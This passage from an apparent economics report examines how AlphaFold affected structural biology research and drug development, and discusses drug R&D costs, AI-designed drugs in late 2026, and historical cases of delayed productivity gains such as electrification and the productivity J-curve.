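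If the figures for structures and papers both hold for the same researchers, their papers contain over 40% more structures on average than before. A paper also needs a question worth asking, experiments on what the protein does, and months of writing and review. Making structures easier to obtain lets researchers put more of them into a paper, but does little to speed up the other work.

Some gains may also have reduced what other laboratories produced. Laboratories compete for grants, trained staff and time at large x-ray facilities, so one that solves its structures faster can use facility time that another would have had. AlphaFold users would then produce more while the field's total output stayed the same. None of these studies measures this competition directly, so its importance is unknown.

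### Whether research moved into new territory

Even if the number of experiments has stayed steady, the proteins people study may have changed. AlphaFold might encourage researchers to try unfamiliar proteins, because they now have a predicted structure to start from. Or it might draw them towards familiar ones, where its predictions are often best.

Sun and colleagues found that researchers worked on more unfamiliar proteins after AlphaFold's release than they would have if the earlier trend had continued. They grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 70% identical, and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group at least a year before. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among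 proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence. Papers that cited AlphaFold covered 38% more novel proteins than other papers from the same years, and there was no clear break in the trend among papers that did not cite it.

The 4.4 points depend on the assumption that the share would have kept falling in a straight line. Laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic, and other AI tools for proteins appeared at about the same time. But neither would obviously affect only the confidently predicted proteins, so AlphaFold is a good explanation for at least part of the break in the trend.

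Sun and colleagues also found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold fitted their x-ray data less well, but the difference disappeared when they compared structures with equally sharp data. AlphaFold users were apparently attempting harder proteins, which give blurrier x-ray patterns, so simple counts of structures or measures of quality will understate what AlphaFold helped them do.

Mohnen and Gans reach nearly the opposite conclusion. For each of 530,495 proteins, they calculated coverage, the fraction of amino acids that AlphaFold predicts with a confidence of at least 70, then checked whether laboratories changed how often they worked on well-predicted proteins after 2021. Follow-up structures of already solved proteins rose by 64% for a fully covered protein compared with one with no usable prediction. The rise was 21% for the best-covered quarter of proteins compared with the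 worst-covered quarter, a more typical difference.

The number of proteins solved for the first time did not rise after AlphaFold. Those solved were more often close to proteins with known structures, and new families and new kinds of fold became less common. The main estimate is that full AlphaFold coverage made a protein 31% less likely to have its structure solved for the first time. But Mohnen and Gans ran the same test on years before AlphaFold existed and also found a decline, so part of the decline had already begun.

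Mohnen and Gans include only proteins that SwissProt listed before 2017, while Sun and colleagues use the whole archive, so structures of more recently discovered proteins can raise novelty in the second study without affecting the first. The studies also ask slightly different questions. Sun and colleagues measure whether the field has stopped becoming less adventurous, which can happen even if good predictions do not make any particular unsolved protein more likely to get its first structure. These differences may not settle the disagreement, because both studies concern confidently predicted proteins and only one finds more exploration among them.

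The evidence is more consistent outside structural biology. Sun and colleagues estimate that, among biomedical papers that use structures, the share studying genes without an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend by 2025. This supports the shift that Hill and Stein found with a different database and method. Researchers who only use structures appear to have changed what they study more clearly than those who produce them.

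Researchers also disagree about whether experimenters now avoid proteins that AlphaFold already predicts well. Hill and Stein looked up AlphaFold's confidence score for each new experimental structure. Avoiding such proteins would have lowered the average score. It fell by only one point, which is tiny because the scores of individual structures typically differ from the average by about ten. They report, however, that Jerry Qian (2026) found that, within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from proteins with average scores above 90, especially where few other researchers needed the structure.

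Both findings can be true. The average over the whole archive covers many kinds of protein, and a change in the balance between them can hide a shift within each kind. It also combines first structures with follow-ups, which make up 88.5% of the deposits that Mohnen and Gans study. If laboratories skip some first structures of well-predicted proteins but do more follow-up work on other proteins, the average will hardly change. In that case, AlphaFold has replaced some experiments, mostly ones whose results few people were waiting for and which would only have confirmed a shape it already predicts well.

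### Why laboratories still run experiments

Crystallographers point out that even AlphaFold's confident predictions can be wrong, so an experimental structure can still be worth $100,000 when a good prediction is free. In a study cited by Hill and Stein, Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predicted and experimental structures and estimated that around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. Such errors may not matter to someone who wants a rough idea of what a protein does, but they matter a great deal to a chemist designing a drug if a misplaced amino acid is in the pocket where the drug has to fit.

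*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) notes that AlphaFold's accuracy also drops significantly for flexible proteins, membrane proteins, and large proteins made of several distinct parts. Membrane proteins are common drug targets, so AlphaFold is less accurate for some of the structures that people most want.

A more basic limitation is that many proteins change shape as they work, while AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one shape. Metamorphic proteins are an extreme case because they switch between two or more stable folds. *Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025) explains that AlphaFold learned from examples that paired each sequence with a single structure, so by default it predicts one fold and misses the others. Ordinary proteins change shape less, but they may still open, close or bend when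 they bind another molecule. An experimenter can add a drug or change the acidity, for example, and see which shape the protein takes.

Structural biologists may also prefer to continue these experiments even where a new structure adds little, because they have spent years learning to do them and many have permanent jobs. Hill and Stein take this possibility seriously, but note that leading journals still publish the results, which suggests that other scientists value them. Publication is fairly weak evidence of this, since the referees are often structural biologists themselves.

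The kinds of structures that laboratories now produce are better evidence. Mohnen and Gans find that for well-predicted proteins, the large increase was in structures showing the protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule, which AlphaFold 2 does not provide. Structures that merely extend or sharpen the known static shape rose less, and that estimate is less certain. Researchers acting purely out of habit would have had little reason to shift the mix toward what AlphaFold 2 lacks. Habit may still explain some of the experiments, because a count of structures shows what laboratories chose to do, not whether each result was worth its cost.

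AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, will make it easier to judge whether laboratories still determine protein structures by experiment out of habit. It predicts the structures of proteins bound to drugs, DNA and other molecules, so it offers an alternative to some of the experiments that its predecessor could not replace. If those predictions become accurate enough for most purposes and laboratories keep determining the same kinds of structures by experiment at the same rate, habit will be a much stronger explanation than it is now.

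## Why better protein structures have not yet meant more medicines

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. When AlphaFold 2 won a contest for predicting protein structures in 2020, the biologist Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, said it would change medicine. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, and a chemist who knows the protein's shape has a better idea of which molecules will fit.

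### From a protein to a medicine

Hill and Stein illustrate the steps of drug development with saquinavir, the first of a family of HIV drugs. Researchers begin by choosing a target, the protein the drug should act on. In the 1980s they found that HIV could not produce infectious copies of itself without an enzyme called protease. This gave structural biologists a strong reason to work out the enzyme's shape, which they first reported in 1989.

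Chemists then look for a molecule that binds to the target, and this is where a structure helps most. They can use it to simulate which compounds are likely to fit before doing any experiments. Once they have a promising compound, the structure shows how it sits in the binding site and which parts of the compound to change. HIV protease, for example, has a well-defined binding site, and chemists designed molecules to fit it closely.

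Researchers then test the drug in animals, measuring how the body absorbs it and breaks it down, and looking for damage to organs or DNA. If the results are good enough, the FDA allows human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. The whole process usually takes 10 to 15 years, but saquinavir won approval in 1995 after only about six because regulators sped up their reviews of AIDS drugs.

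In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Paul, Mytelka and colleagues at the drug maker Eli Lilly estimated the time, cost and failure rate of each stage of drug R&D. They combined the company's data with industry benchmarks and gave costs in 2008 dollars.

| Stage | Help from a structure | Years | Cost per attempt | Failure rate | Spending per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that bind | Large | 1.0 | $1 million | 20% | $24 million |
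| Picking the best of them | Large | 1.5 | $2.5 million | 25% | $49 million |
| Refining the molecule | Large | 2.0 | $10 million | 15% | $146 million |
| Animal tests | Small | 1.0 | $5 million | 31% | $62 million |
| Phase 1 | Indirect | 1.5 | $15 million | 46% | $128 million |
| Phase 2 | Indirect | 2.5 | $40 million | 66% | $185 million |
| Phase 3 | Indirect | 2.5 | $150 million | 30% | $235 million |
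| Regulatory review | None | 1.5 | $40 million | 9% | $44 million |
| Total | | 13.5 | | | $873 million |

The last column includes the failures. A company has to start about 24 projects to get one approved drug, and human trials account for 63% of the spending. The figures leave out the research that goes into choosing a target.

FDA figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI imply that about 6% of drugs pass all three phases, compared with 13% in the table. Like the table, they put Phase 2 success at about a third, but they put Phase 1 success at about 70% and Phase 3 success at only 25% to 30%. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives a total of up to $2.6 billion and 15 years per drug. Cost estimates that large usually include the return investors could have earned elsewhere, and Paul and colleagues get about $1.8 billion when they add it.

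### What a free structure would save

Suppose a company solves a new structure for each of the 24 projects it runs per approved drug, at $300,000 each, the top of the usual range. The total would be about $7 million, or 0.8% of what it spends per approved drug. If structures were free, the same budget would produce about 0.8% more drugs. Even that overstates the gain, because the public archive already holds structures of many targets. Chemists also want to see the protein with their own compound bound to it, which AlphaFold 2 does not predict.

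The saving in time could be larger. If a structure takes a year to determine and all other work has to wait for it, having it immediately brings the drug forward by a year, about 7% of the total development time. Patients gain from that, but the company still starts the same number of projects each year, so after one batch of drugs arrives early, new drugs appear at the old rate.

The gains are much larger if structures also help drugs succeed in trials, because developers then pay for fewer failed drugs per success. The next table shows how several changes affect the estimates by Paul and colleagues.

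| Change | Spending per approved drug | Extra drugs for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Structures are free | $866 million | 0.8% |
| All work before animal tests is free | $654 million | 33% |
| Phase 2 success rises from 34% to 40% | $784 million | 11% |
| Phase 2 success rises from 34% to 50% | $683 million | 28% |
| Failure rates halve in all three phases | $435 million | 100% |

Raising Phase 2 success from 34% to 34.4% would save as much money as getting protein structures for free. Whether better structures can produce even that small rise depends on why drugs fail. *Phase II and phase III failures* (Harrison, 2016) found that, among failures between 2013 and 2015 with a stated reason, about half were due to lack of efficacy and about a quarter to safety problems. A good structure can help with safety, because chemists can use it to design a molecule that binds its target but not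 similar proteins. It helps much less with efficacy, because a drug that blocks the wrong protein won't treat the disease, however well it binds.

Bilodeau reports that drugs developed with AI have done better than others in Phase 1 but may not keep this advantage in later phases. If Phase 1 success rose from 54% to 80% and later success rates stayed the same, spending per approved drug would fall by 15%. If all the additional drugs that passed Phase 1 then failed in Phase 2, spending per approved drug would rise by 10%, because companies would be paying for more Phase 2 trials without getting more approvals.

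### Binding experiments on newly predicted proteins

Few drugs based on AlphaFold's predictions could have reached patients yet, so Hill and Stein looked for an earlier sign of its effect. They used ChEMBL, a public database of more than 24 million measurements of how compounds interact with drug targets. Popular targets can have thousands of measurements; the serotonin transporter, which many antidepressants act on, has 16,113 from 963 experiments.

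Hill and Stein compared proteins solved before AlphaFold with unsolved ones, as they had for basic research. After AlphaFold's release, measurements on the unsolved proteins rose by about 2% relative to the solved ones, which is indistinguishable from no change. But the 95% range implied by their standard error runs from a fall of 22% to a rise of 34%, which includes the relative rise of 16% to 25% they found in basic research. Drug research could therefore have responded as strongly as basic research without the study detecting it. The data do rule out a much larger shift toward the unsolved proteins, such as a doubling.

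ChEMBL's curators collect measurements mainly from published papers and patents, but drug companies never publish many of their binding experiments. A company with a promising new target has good reason to keep it secret, so the missing experiments may include many of the earliest responses to AlphaFold. Publication also takes time, and the data end in 2024. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the result as consistent with a bottleneck in basic biology, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is also consistent with a fairly strong response and no bottleneck.

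Hill and Stein's baseline averages for 2017 to 2020 imply that the 8% of proteins with a solved structure received about 84% of all binding measurements. Even a 34% rise in measurements of the other proteins would have increased the total by only about 5%.

### Whether the useful targets were already solved

If better structures really did not affect drug research, one possible reason is that structural biologists had already solved the proteins that matter. They spent fifty years on this work and often chose proteins known to play a part in a disease. Binding experiments are concentrated on solved proteins, which fits this explanation.

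Hill and Stein doubt this explanation. They cite an American research programme, Illuminating the Druggable Genome, which estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins. Approved drugs act on only about 15% of these, or fewer than 700. Much research still focuses on proteins that scientists knew before they mapped the human genome in the early 2000s, which Hill and Stein think probably reflects habit more than scientific promise. But a protein that can bind a drug is not necessarily worth targeting, and the estimate doesn't show how many of the 4,500 lacked a structure in 2021. It therefore weakens the explanation without ruling it out.

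Another possible explanation is that biologists know too little about what the newly predicted proteins do. Researchers knew that HIV needed its protease before they had the enzyme's structure. But for many of the proteins in AlphaFold's predictions, biologists have a structure and no evidence that blocking the protein would help patients. Getting that evidence requires experiments in cells and animals, which a predicted structure does not speed up much.

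Some of this work seems to be under way. Research on how proteins relate to disease began to shift towards unsolved proteins around 2023, and by 2024 research on them had risen by at least 60% relative to research on solved proteins. If missing knowledge is the obstacle, binding experiments on the same proteins should follow within a few years. If the number of those experiments stays flat while evidence about disease grows, the view that the good targets were already solved will look much stronger. For now, missing knowledge is the better explanation, since it accounts for both why basic research has grown and why drug research has not surged.

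A third possibility is that predicted structures were not good enough for chemists. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company founded in 2021 and led by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, presented software meant to bridge "the gap between structure prediction and real-world drug discovery". On a difficult test of predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, the software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Still, inaccurate predictions would not have stopped laboratories from testing a protein they thought was important, because they can run binding experiments without any structure.

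### When better tools speed up research

Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory with a fixed budget, which supplied one of the formulas for an unlimited task, can also handle tools that improve and spread to new tasks. AI's effect in the model depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The strength of the bottlenecks is a number θ, related to the elasticity of substitution by σ = 1/(1 − θ). Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. In that case,

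progress is multiplied by 1 / [ (s/√λ) × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s) ]²

where s is the share of the budget spent on machines, γ is the share of tasks they do, λ is how many times better they become, and ρ is the fraction of human tasks that people keep. Jones's examples start with machines taking a third of the budget and doing half the tasks.

| Change | Progress is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do | 2.25 |
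| The same, but only for the half of machine tasks that AI can do | 1.44 |
| Machines take over all human tasks but get no better | 2.25 |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

The second row is lower because laboratories also need microscopes, centrifuges and buildings, which intelligence does not replace. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold increase in the rate of progress. To reach that, AI has to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however good it is. If it takes over 60%, machines must become about 100 times better, but if it takes over 80%, about ten times better is enough.

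AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well, but this is a very small share of the work of developing a drug. If structures account for 0.8% of the cost of a new drug, an unlimited supply of them speeds up progress by 1.7% in this model. Jones similarly argues that AlphaFold's huge gain at one task does little by itself for drug design as a whole. Health has further bottlenecks because people depend on many organs, so a drug that cured one kind of heart disease would still leave its patients exposed to cancer and dementia.

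The evidence for θ = −1 comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated how a team's results depend on its members' abilities in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found θ below zero in every field, and typically about −1. These estimates measure how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one, but a computer might be better or worse at making up for a missing clinical trial.

Scientists' own accounts suggest that testing is becoming a bottleneck. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. We would expect backlogs to grow if AI speeds up thinking more than testing. But this is weak evidence,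 because the answers are personal impressions and a backlog can also grow when a laboratory loses money or staff.

The model may still be too optimistic about drugs. With θ = −1, making all the work before animal tests free would speed up progress by 78%, compared with 33% in the earlier table. The gain is larger because the model's laboratory can do far more early work and get more out of the same number of trials. This depends on extra early work producing candidates that are more likely to succeed, an approach the drug industry has already tried on a large scale.

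### Cheap sequencing and screening

Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips keep getting better.

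During the same period, several early steps in drug discovery became much faster or cheaper. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. High-throughput screening, in which robots test large collections of compounds against a protein, cut the cost of each test about tenfold from the mid-1990s. X-ray crystallographers needed at least a thousand times fewer hours to calculate a protein structure than they had fifty years earlier. Drug productivity kept declining even as structures became easier to obtain, before AlphaFold brought a second large reduction in the work required.

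Once scientists could read whole bacterial genomes, GlaxoSmithKline used them to identify proteins that bacteria need to survive, then screened compounds against those proteins to look for new antibiotics. Payne, Gwynn and colleagues (2007) report in *Drugs for bad bugs* that the company ran 67 of these screens between 1995 and 2001 and found only five compounds worth pursuing. Part of the problem was that, although the company had plenty of targets and could test them quickly, its collection contained few molecules suited to getting inside bacteria.

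Scannell and Bosley (2016) argue more generally in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that early tests are useful only to the extent that they predict what happens in patients. They calculate that raising the correlation between test results and patient outcomes by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even 100 times as many compounds.

Suppose scores in a laboratory test follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3 with how well compounds work in people. The best of 1,000 compounds will typically score 3.24 standard deviations above average in the laboratory, and the best of a million will score 4.86. Their expected quality in patients is 0.3 times those scores, or 0.97 and 1.46 standard deviations above average. Testing a thousand times as many compounds therefore raises expected quality by half. A test with a correlation of 0.45 would achieve the same result with only 1,000 compounds.

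Eroom's law has other causes too. Scannell and colleagues point out that new drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap older ones, that regulators have become more cautious, and that companies spent freely when profits were high. Without cheap sequencing and screening, productivity might have fallen faster. Cheaper early steps were not enough to stop the decline, but the record does not show how much they helped.

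Sequencing later helped in another way, by letting geneticists compare the DNA of many people to see which genes affect disease. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs whose targets had genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development. This may be partly because genetic evidence is easier to find for diseases that scientists already understand well. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Eroom's Law*, found that the long decline in drug research productivity had stopped around 2010, and they gave better genetic evidence as one likely reason. Protein structures could have a similar effect if they help biologists identify which proteins cause disease.

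### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

Companies now use AI to choose drug targets and design molecules as well as to predict protein structures. Of the resulting drugs, the closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

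People disagree about whether zasocitinib is an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the company's head of research does not call it an AI drug. Doctors also already knew from Sotyktu, the first drug of the same class, that blocking the protein zasocitinib targets treats psoriasis. Zasocitinib did better than Sotyktu in a phase III trial (Chu, *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*).

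Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has a stronger claim because AI identified the target and designed the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in Phase 3. The trial will follow about 320 patients for a year, which is a much better test of a drug for a slowly worsening disease.

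*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that AI can take a project from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. Paul and colleagues estimate four and a half years for the same work. After that, Zhavoronkov said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost eleven years later. That is nearly three years less than the total in the table, so the later stages are taking at least as long as usual. Recruiting patients for Phase 3 alone should last until November 2028.

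Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise GB-0895, an asthma antibody now in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, and expects the main results in late 2028 or early 2029. Its target was also familiar, since regulators had approved another antibody against the same protein in 2021. Two of these three drugs act on proteins that other companies had already shown to be good targets, which fits the view that biological knowledge is scarcer than molecules. Three drugs are too few to prove it, and cautious companies prefer familiar targets anyway. Bilodeau also describes a failure from the riskier approach. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial.

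Isomorphic Labs, the company most closely connected to AlphaFold, has not yet tested a drug in people. In November 2026, it announced that it had raised $5 billion, had good preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases, and was moving its first drugs toward clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). At $2.6 billion per approved drug, the money would pay for about two. Paul and colleagues allow five and a half years for everything before Phase 1, and the company is about five years old, so it is not late. But it has not reached trials much sooner than usual either, perhaps because it spent much of that time building its software.

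## Whether the effects were delayed or went unmeasured

The small effects of some narrow systems may only be delayed. Electric motors took about forty years to change American factories, and AlphaFold has had six to change medicine. Or the gains may already have arrived in forms that official statistics do not count.

### Rebuilding factories around the electric motor

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the walls had to be strong enough to hold the shafts. Owners often had to stop the whole plant to change anything in one department. When owners first bought electric motors, many kept this layout and used each motor to turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines, which saved some energy but changed little else.

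The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the full change to 1880–1930. Wires can go almost anywhere, so owners could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. Work moved faster, and a repair in one department no longer stopped the others.

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of a delayed payoff. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

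Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and replacing a sound building would have cost more than it saved on shafts and belts. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because power companies largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could build regional networks.

The surge had other causes besides motors. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. British factories had electrified about as fully as American ones by the end of the 1930s, yet TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Britain had troubles of its own in those years, but the comparison suggests that the same technology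 can raise productivity by very different amounts depending on the conditions around it.

The American surge was also concentrated in manufacturing, where TFP rose by 76% over the decade, compared with 22% in the private economy as a whole. Income per person stayed close to its long-run path of 2% growth a year. If narrow systems are following the path of the electric motor, we should expect at most a decade or two of faster productivity growth in the industries that rebuild around them.

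### Solow's remark and the surge that ended

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David argued that it was too early to look for the effects there. David and Wright estimate that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electric power had spread through its factories by the start of the century, twenty years before productivity surged.

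Growth in American output per hour did speed up a few years later, from about 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s to roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that information technology accounted for about two thirds of the first percentage point of this increase. But their estimate includes gains from manufacturers getting better at making computers, as well as gains from businesses using more computers, software and communications equipment. Only the gains from use fit David's story, since a chipmaker can improve its chips without any office changing how it works.

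Then the surge faded. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) puts growth in US output per hour at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since. The slowdown extended beyond the United States. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) finds that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Computers therefore only partly support the delay explanation. The gains came late, as David expected, but they lasted about ten years, whereas the surge of the 1920s began an era of fast growth that continued into the 1970s. David and Wright warned in 1999 against predicting the future of computers from the history of electricity, because the pace depends on decisions people have not yet made.

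### How investment can look like falling productivity

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed in 2021 that a new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. They called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape. When a firm adopts the technology, it trains staff, rewrites procedures and tries things that fail. This work creates a valuable new way of running the firm, but national accounts mostly record only the cost of the work.

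Take a firm whose 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work around new software. In the third year, those ten return to production and the whole firm works under the new system.

| | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Recorded output | Output including the redesign at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
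| Year 1 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $10 million |
| Year 2 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $10 million |
| Year 3 | 100 | 0 | $11.5 million | $11.5 million |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% for two years, although nobody has become worse at their job. It then rises to 15% above where it started, which overstates the improvement. The firm put $2 million of work into the redesign. If an asset of that kind has to earn 25% a year to cover interest and wear, then $500,000 of the extra output is an ordinary return on investment, so the true gain in efficiency is 10%.

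The three economists also estimated the size of this effect for computers and software. Corrected for the missing investment, American TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017, so the gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Growth in output per hour had fallen by more than one percentage point, so uncounted investment can explain only a modest part of the slowdown, and even less if the gap was already widening at a similar rate before 2004.

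### Which systems gave firms a reason to reorganise

A J-curve needs a technology that makes it worthwhile to reorganise. General-purpose technologies do this for most industries because they have many uses, keep improving and prompt further inventions. (Economists apply the label freely, and David and Wright suspect that history has not been long enough for all the revolutions on their colleagues' lists.)

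Delay does not explain well why chess engines and calculating machines had limited effects. Chess engines have been superhuman for more than two decades, but an airline or a hospital has no reason to reorganise around one, and no company is still working out how to fit one into its business. Calculating machines gave offices some reason to change, but firms bought them quickly and have had many decades to adapt.

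AlphaFold is an intermediate case. Baily, Byrne and colleagues distinguish general-purpose technologies from inventions in the method of invention, which make research more productive, and argue that generative AI is both. AlphaFold belongs at most to the second group. Laboratories can reorganise around it by studying less familiar proteins or moving staff from determining proteins' structures to testing what they do, and some have begun to. Drug companies may gain more from such changes than from the structures themselves, though long drug trials would still delay the results. But almost nobody outside biology and medicine has reason to change because of it.

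*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why reorganisation can matter so much even within one workflow. In its model, a worker either does a step by hand or gives it to an AI system and checks the result, starting again if the result is wrong. If the system does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last one.

One of their examples has four steps. Two are fairly easy for AI, which succeeds at them 70% of the time. Each takes a worker 8 minutes by hand, or 6 minutes to request from AI and check. Counting repeated attempts, using AI takes an average of 6/0.7, or about 8.6 minutes, so doing the step by hand is faster. The other two steps take 6 minutes each by hand and are hard for AI, which succeeds only 30% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, the worker does them all by hand and the job takes 28 minutes.

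If the two easy steps are next to each other, the system does both before anyone checks. Both succeed 49% of the time, so the pair takes 6/0.49, or 12.2 minutes, instead of 16. The whole job then takes 24.2 minutes, though the AI is no better and the steps are the same. With these numbers, the system is worth using in the alternating order only if it succeeds at easy steps more than 75% of the time, but that threshold falls to 61% when the easy steps are adjacent.

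In the model, improvements in AI therefore save little or nothing until the system passes a threshold. The firm then hands over a longer run of steps, and each further improvement is worth more. Demirer and colleagues propose this as one source of the J-curve. They also find that people give AI a smaller share of the work when the steps it could do are scattered through a workflow. Some of this evidence relies on a language model to put the tasks in order, but the pattern also appears in business processes that practitioners documented. The data show what AI does at work but don't measure how much more those firms produce.

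The model also helps explain why narrow systems seldom produce late surges. A tool that does one step can never take over a series of steps, however good it gets. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure, but a biologist must decide whether to trust the prediction and then do the next step by other means.

### Sectors held back by law

The economist Eli Dourado doubts that reorganisation will be enough, because the main obstacles in some of the largest sectors are legal and political. Land-use rules limit home building, and energy and transport projects wait for permits. Dourado also cites an increase in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and blames most of it on the way the industry works. AI may transform media instead, but media make up perhaps 2% of the world economy, so even a large increase in the number of excellent films would add little to output.

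This differs from David's account, in which a factory owner could remove the old shafts whenever it became profitable. A builder who has found a cheaper way to design apartments cannot remove a zoning law, however much experience he gains with the software.

Laws do change, however, sometimes because a new technology gives people more to lose by keeping them. Electrification sped up once power companies were free of town-by-town regulation, and American regulators shortened drug reviews when patients were dying of AIDS. If AI made some countries much richer than others, governments elsewhere would come under pressure to copy them. Dourado's argument is strongest for technologies whose promised gains are too small to create pressure for legal change, which includes every narrow system discussed so far.

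### What free goods are worth

GDP adds up what people pay for final goods and services, so it can leave out most of the value that consumers and unpaid or publicly funded users get from a free chess engine or protein database. But if a drug company uses a free protein structure to develop a medicine, GDP includes the sales of the medicine. A free tool that makes businesses much more productive should therefore show up in what they sell.

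Valuing AlphaFold's free database by what it would cost to replace gives far too high a figure. Laboratories would have charged at least $100,000 for a typical structure, so the 200 million predictions would be worth $20 trillion, more than half of what the United States produces in a year. Nobody would have paid for most of those structures, and many have probably never been viewed.

Economists therefore prefer to ask how much money people would accept to go without something. Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers ran such experiments online, some of which required participants to give up the service to get the money. In 2016, the median participant wanted about $48 to leave Facebook for a month. In a survey with hypothetical choices, the median respondent wanted $17,530 to go a year without any search engine.

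To see whether sums like these could hide a transformation, suppose true American growth had been 3% a year for ten years while the statistics recorded 2%. By the end, the missing output would be about a tenth of GDP, or more than $3 trillion a year. The value of search engines alone seems to exceed that. If each of roughly 270 million adults values them at $17,530 a year, the total is about $4.7 trillion a year.

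But this sum does not mean that growth was much faster than measured. People who put a high price on search engines have arranged their lives around them, and they would ask even more to give up running water, for which GDP counts only the water bill. Older inventions such as antibiotics and electric light were also worth far more to people than they cost, so counting unpaid value would raise past growth too. Even at face value, the $4.7 trillion built up over about twenty years, so it would add about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 points.

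Cross-country evidence also suggests that unmeasured digital gains did not cause the apparent slowdown after 2004. If they had, the slowdown should look worst in the countries that use the most information technology, but Syverson found in 2017 that it did not. He also calculated that the slowdown had cost the United States at least $2.7 trillion a year in output by then, far more than published estimates of what the internet was worth to consumers.

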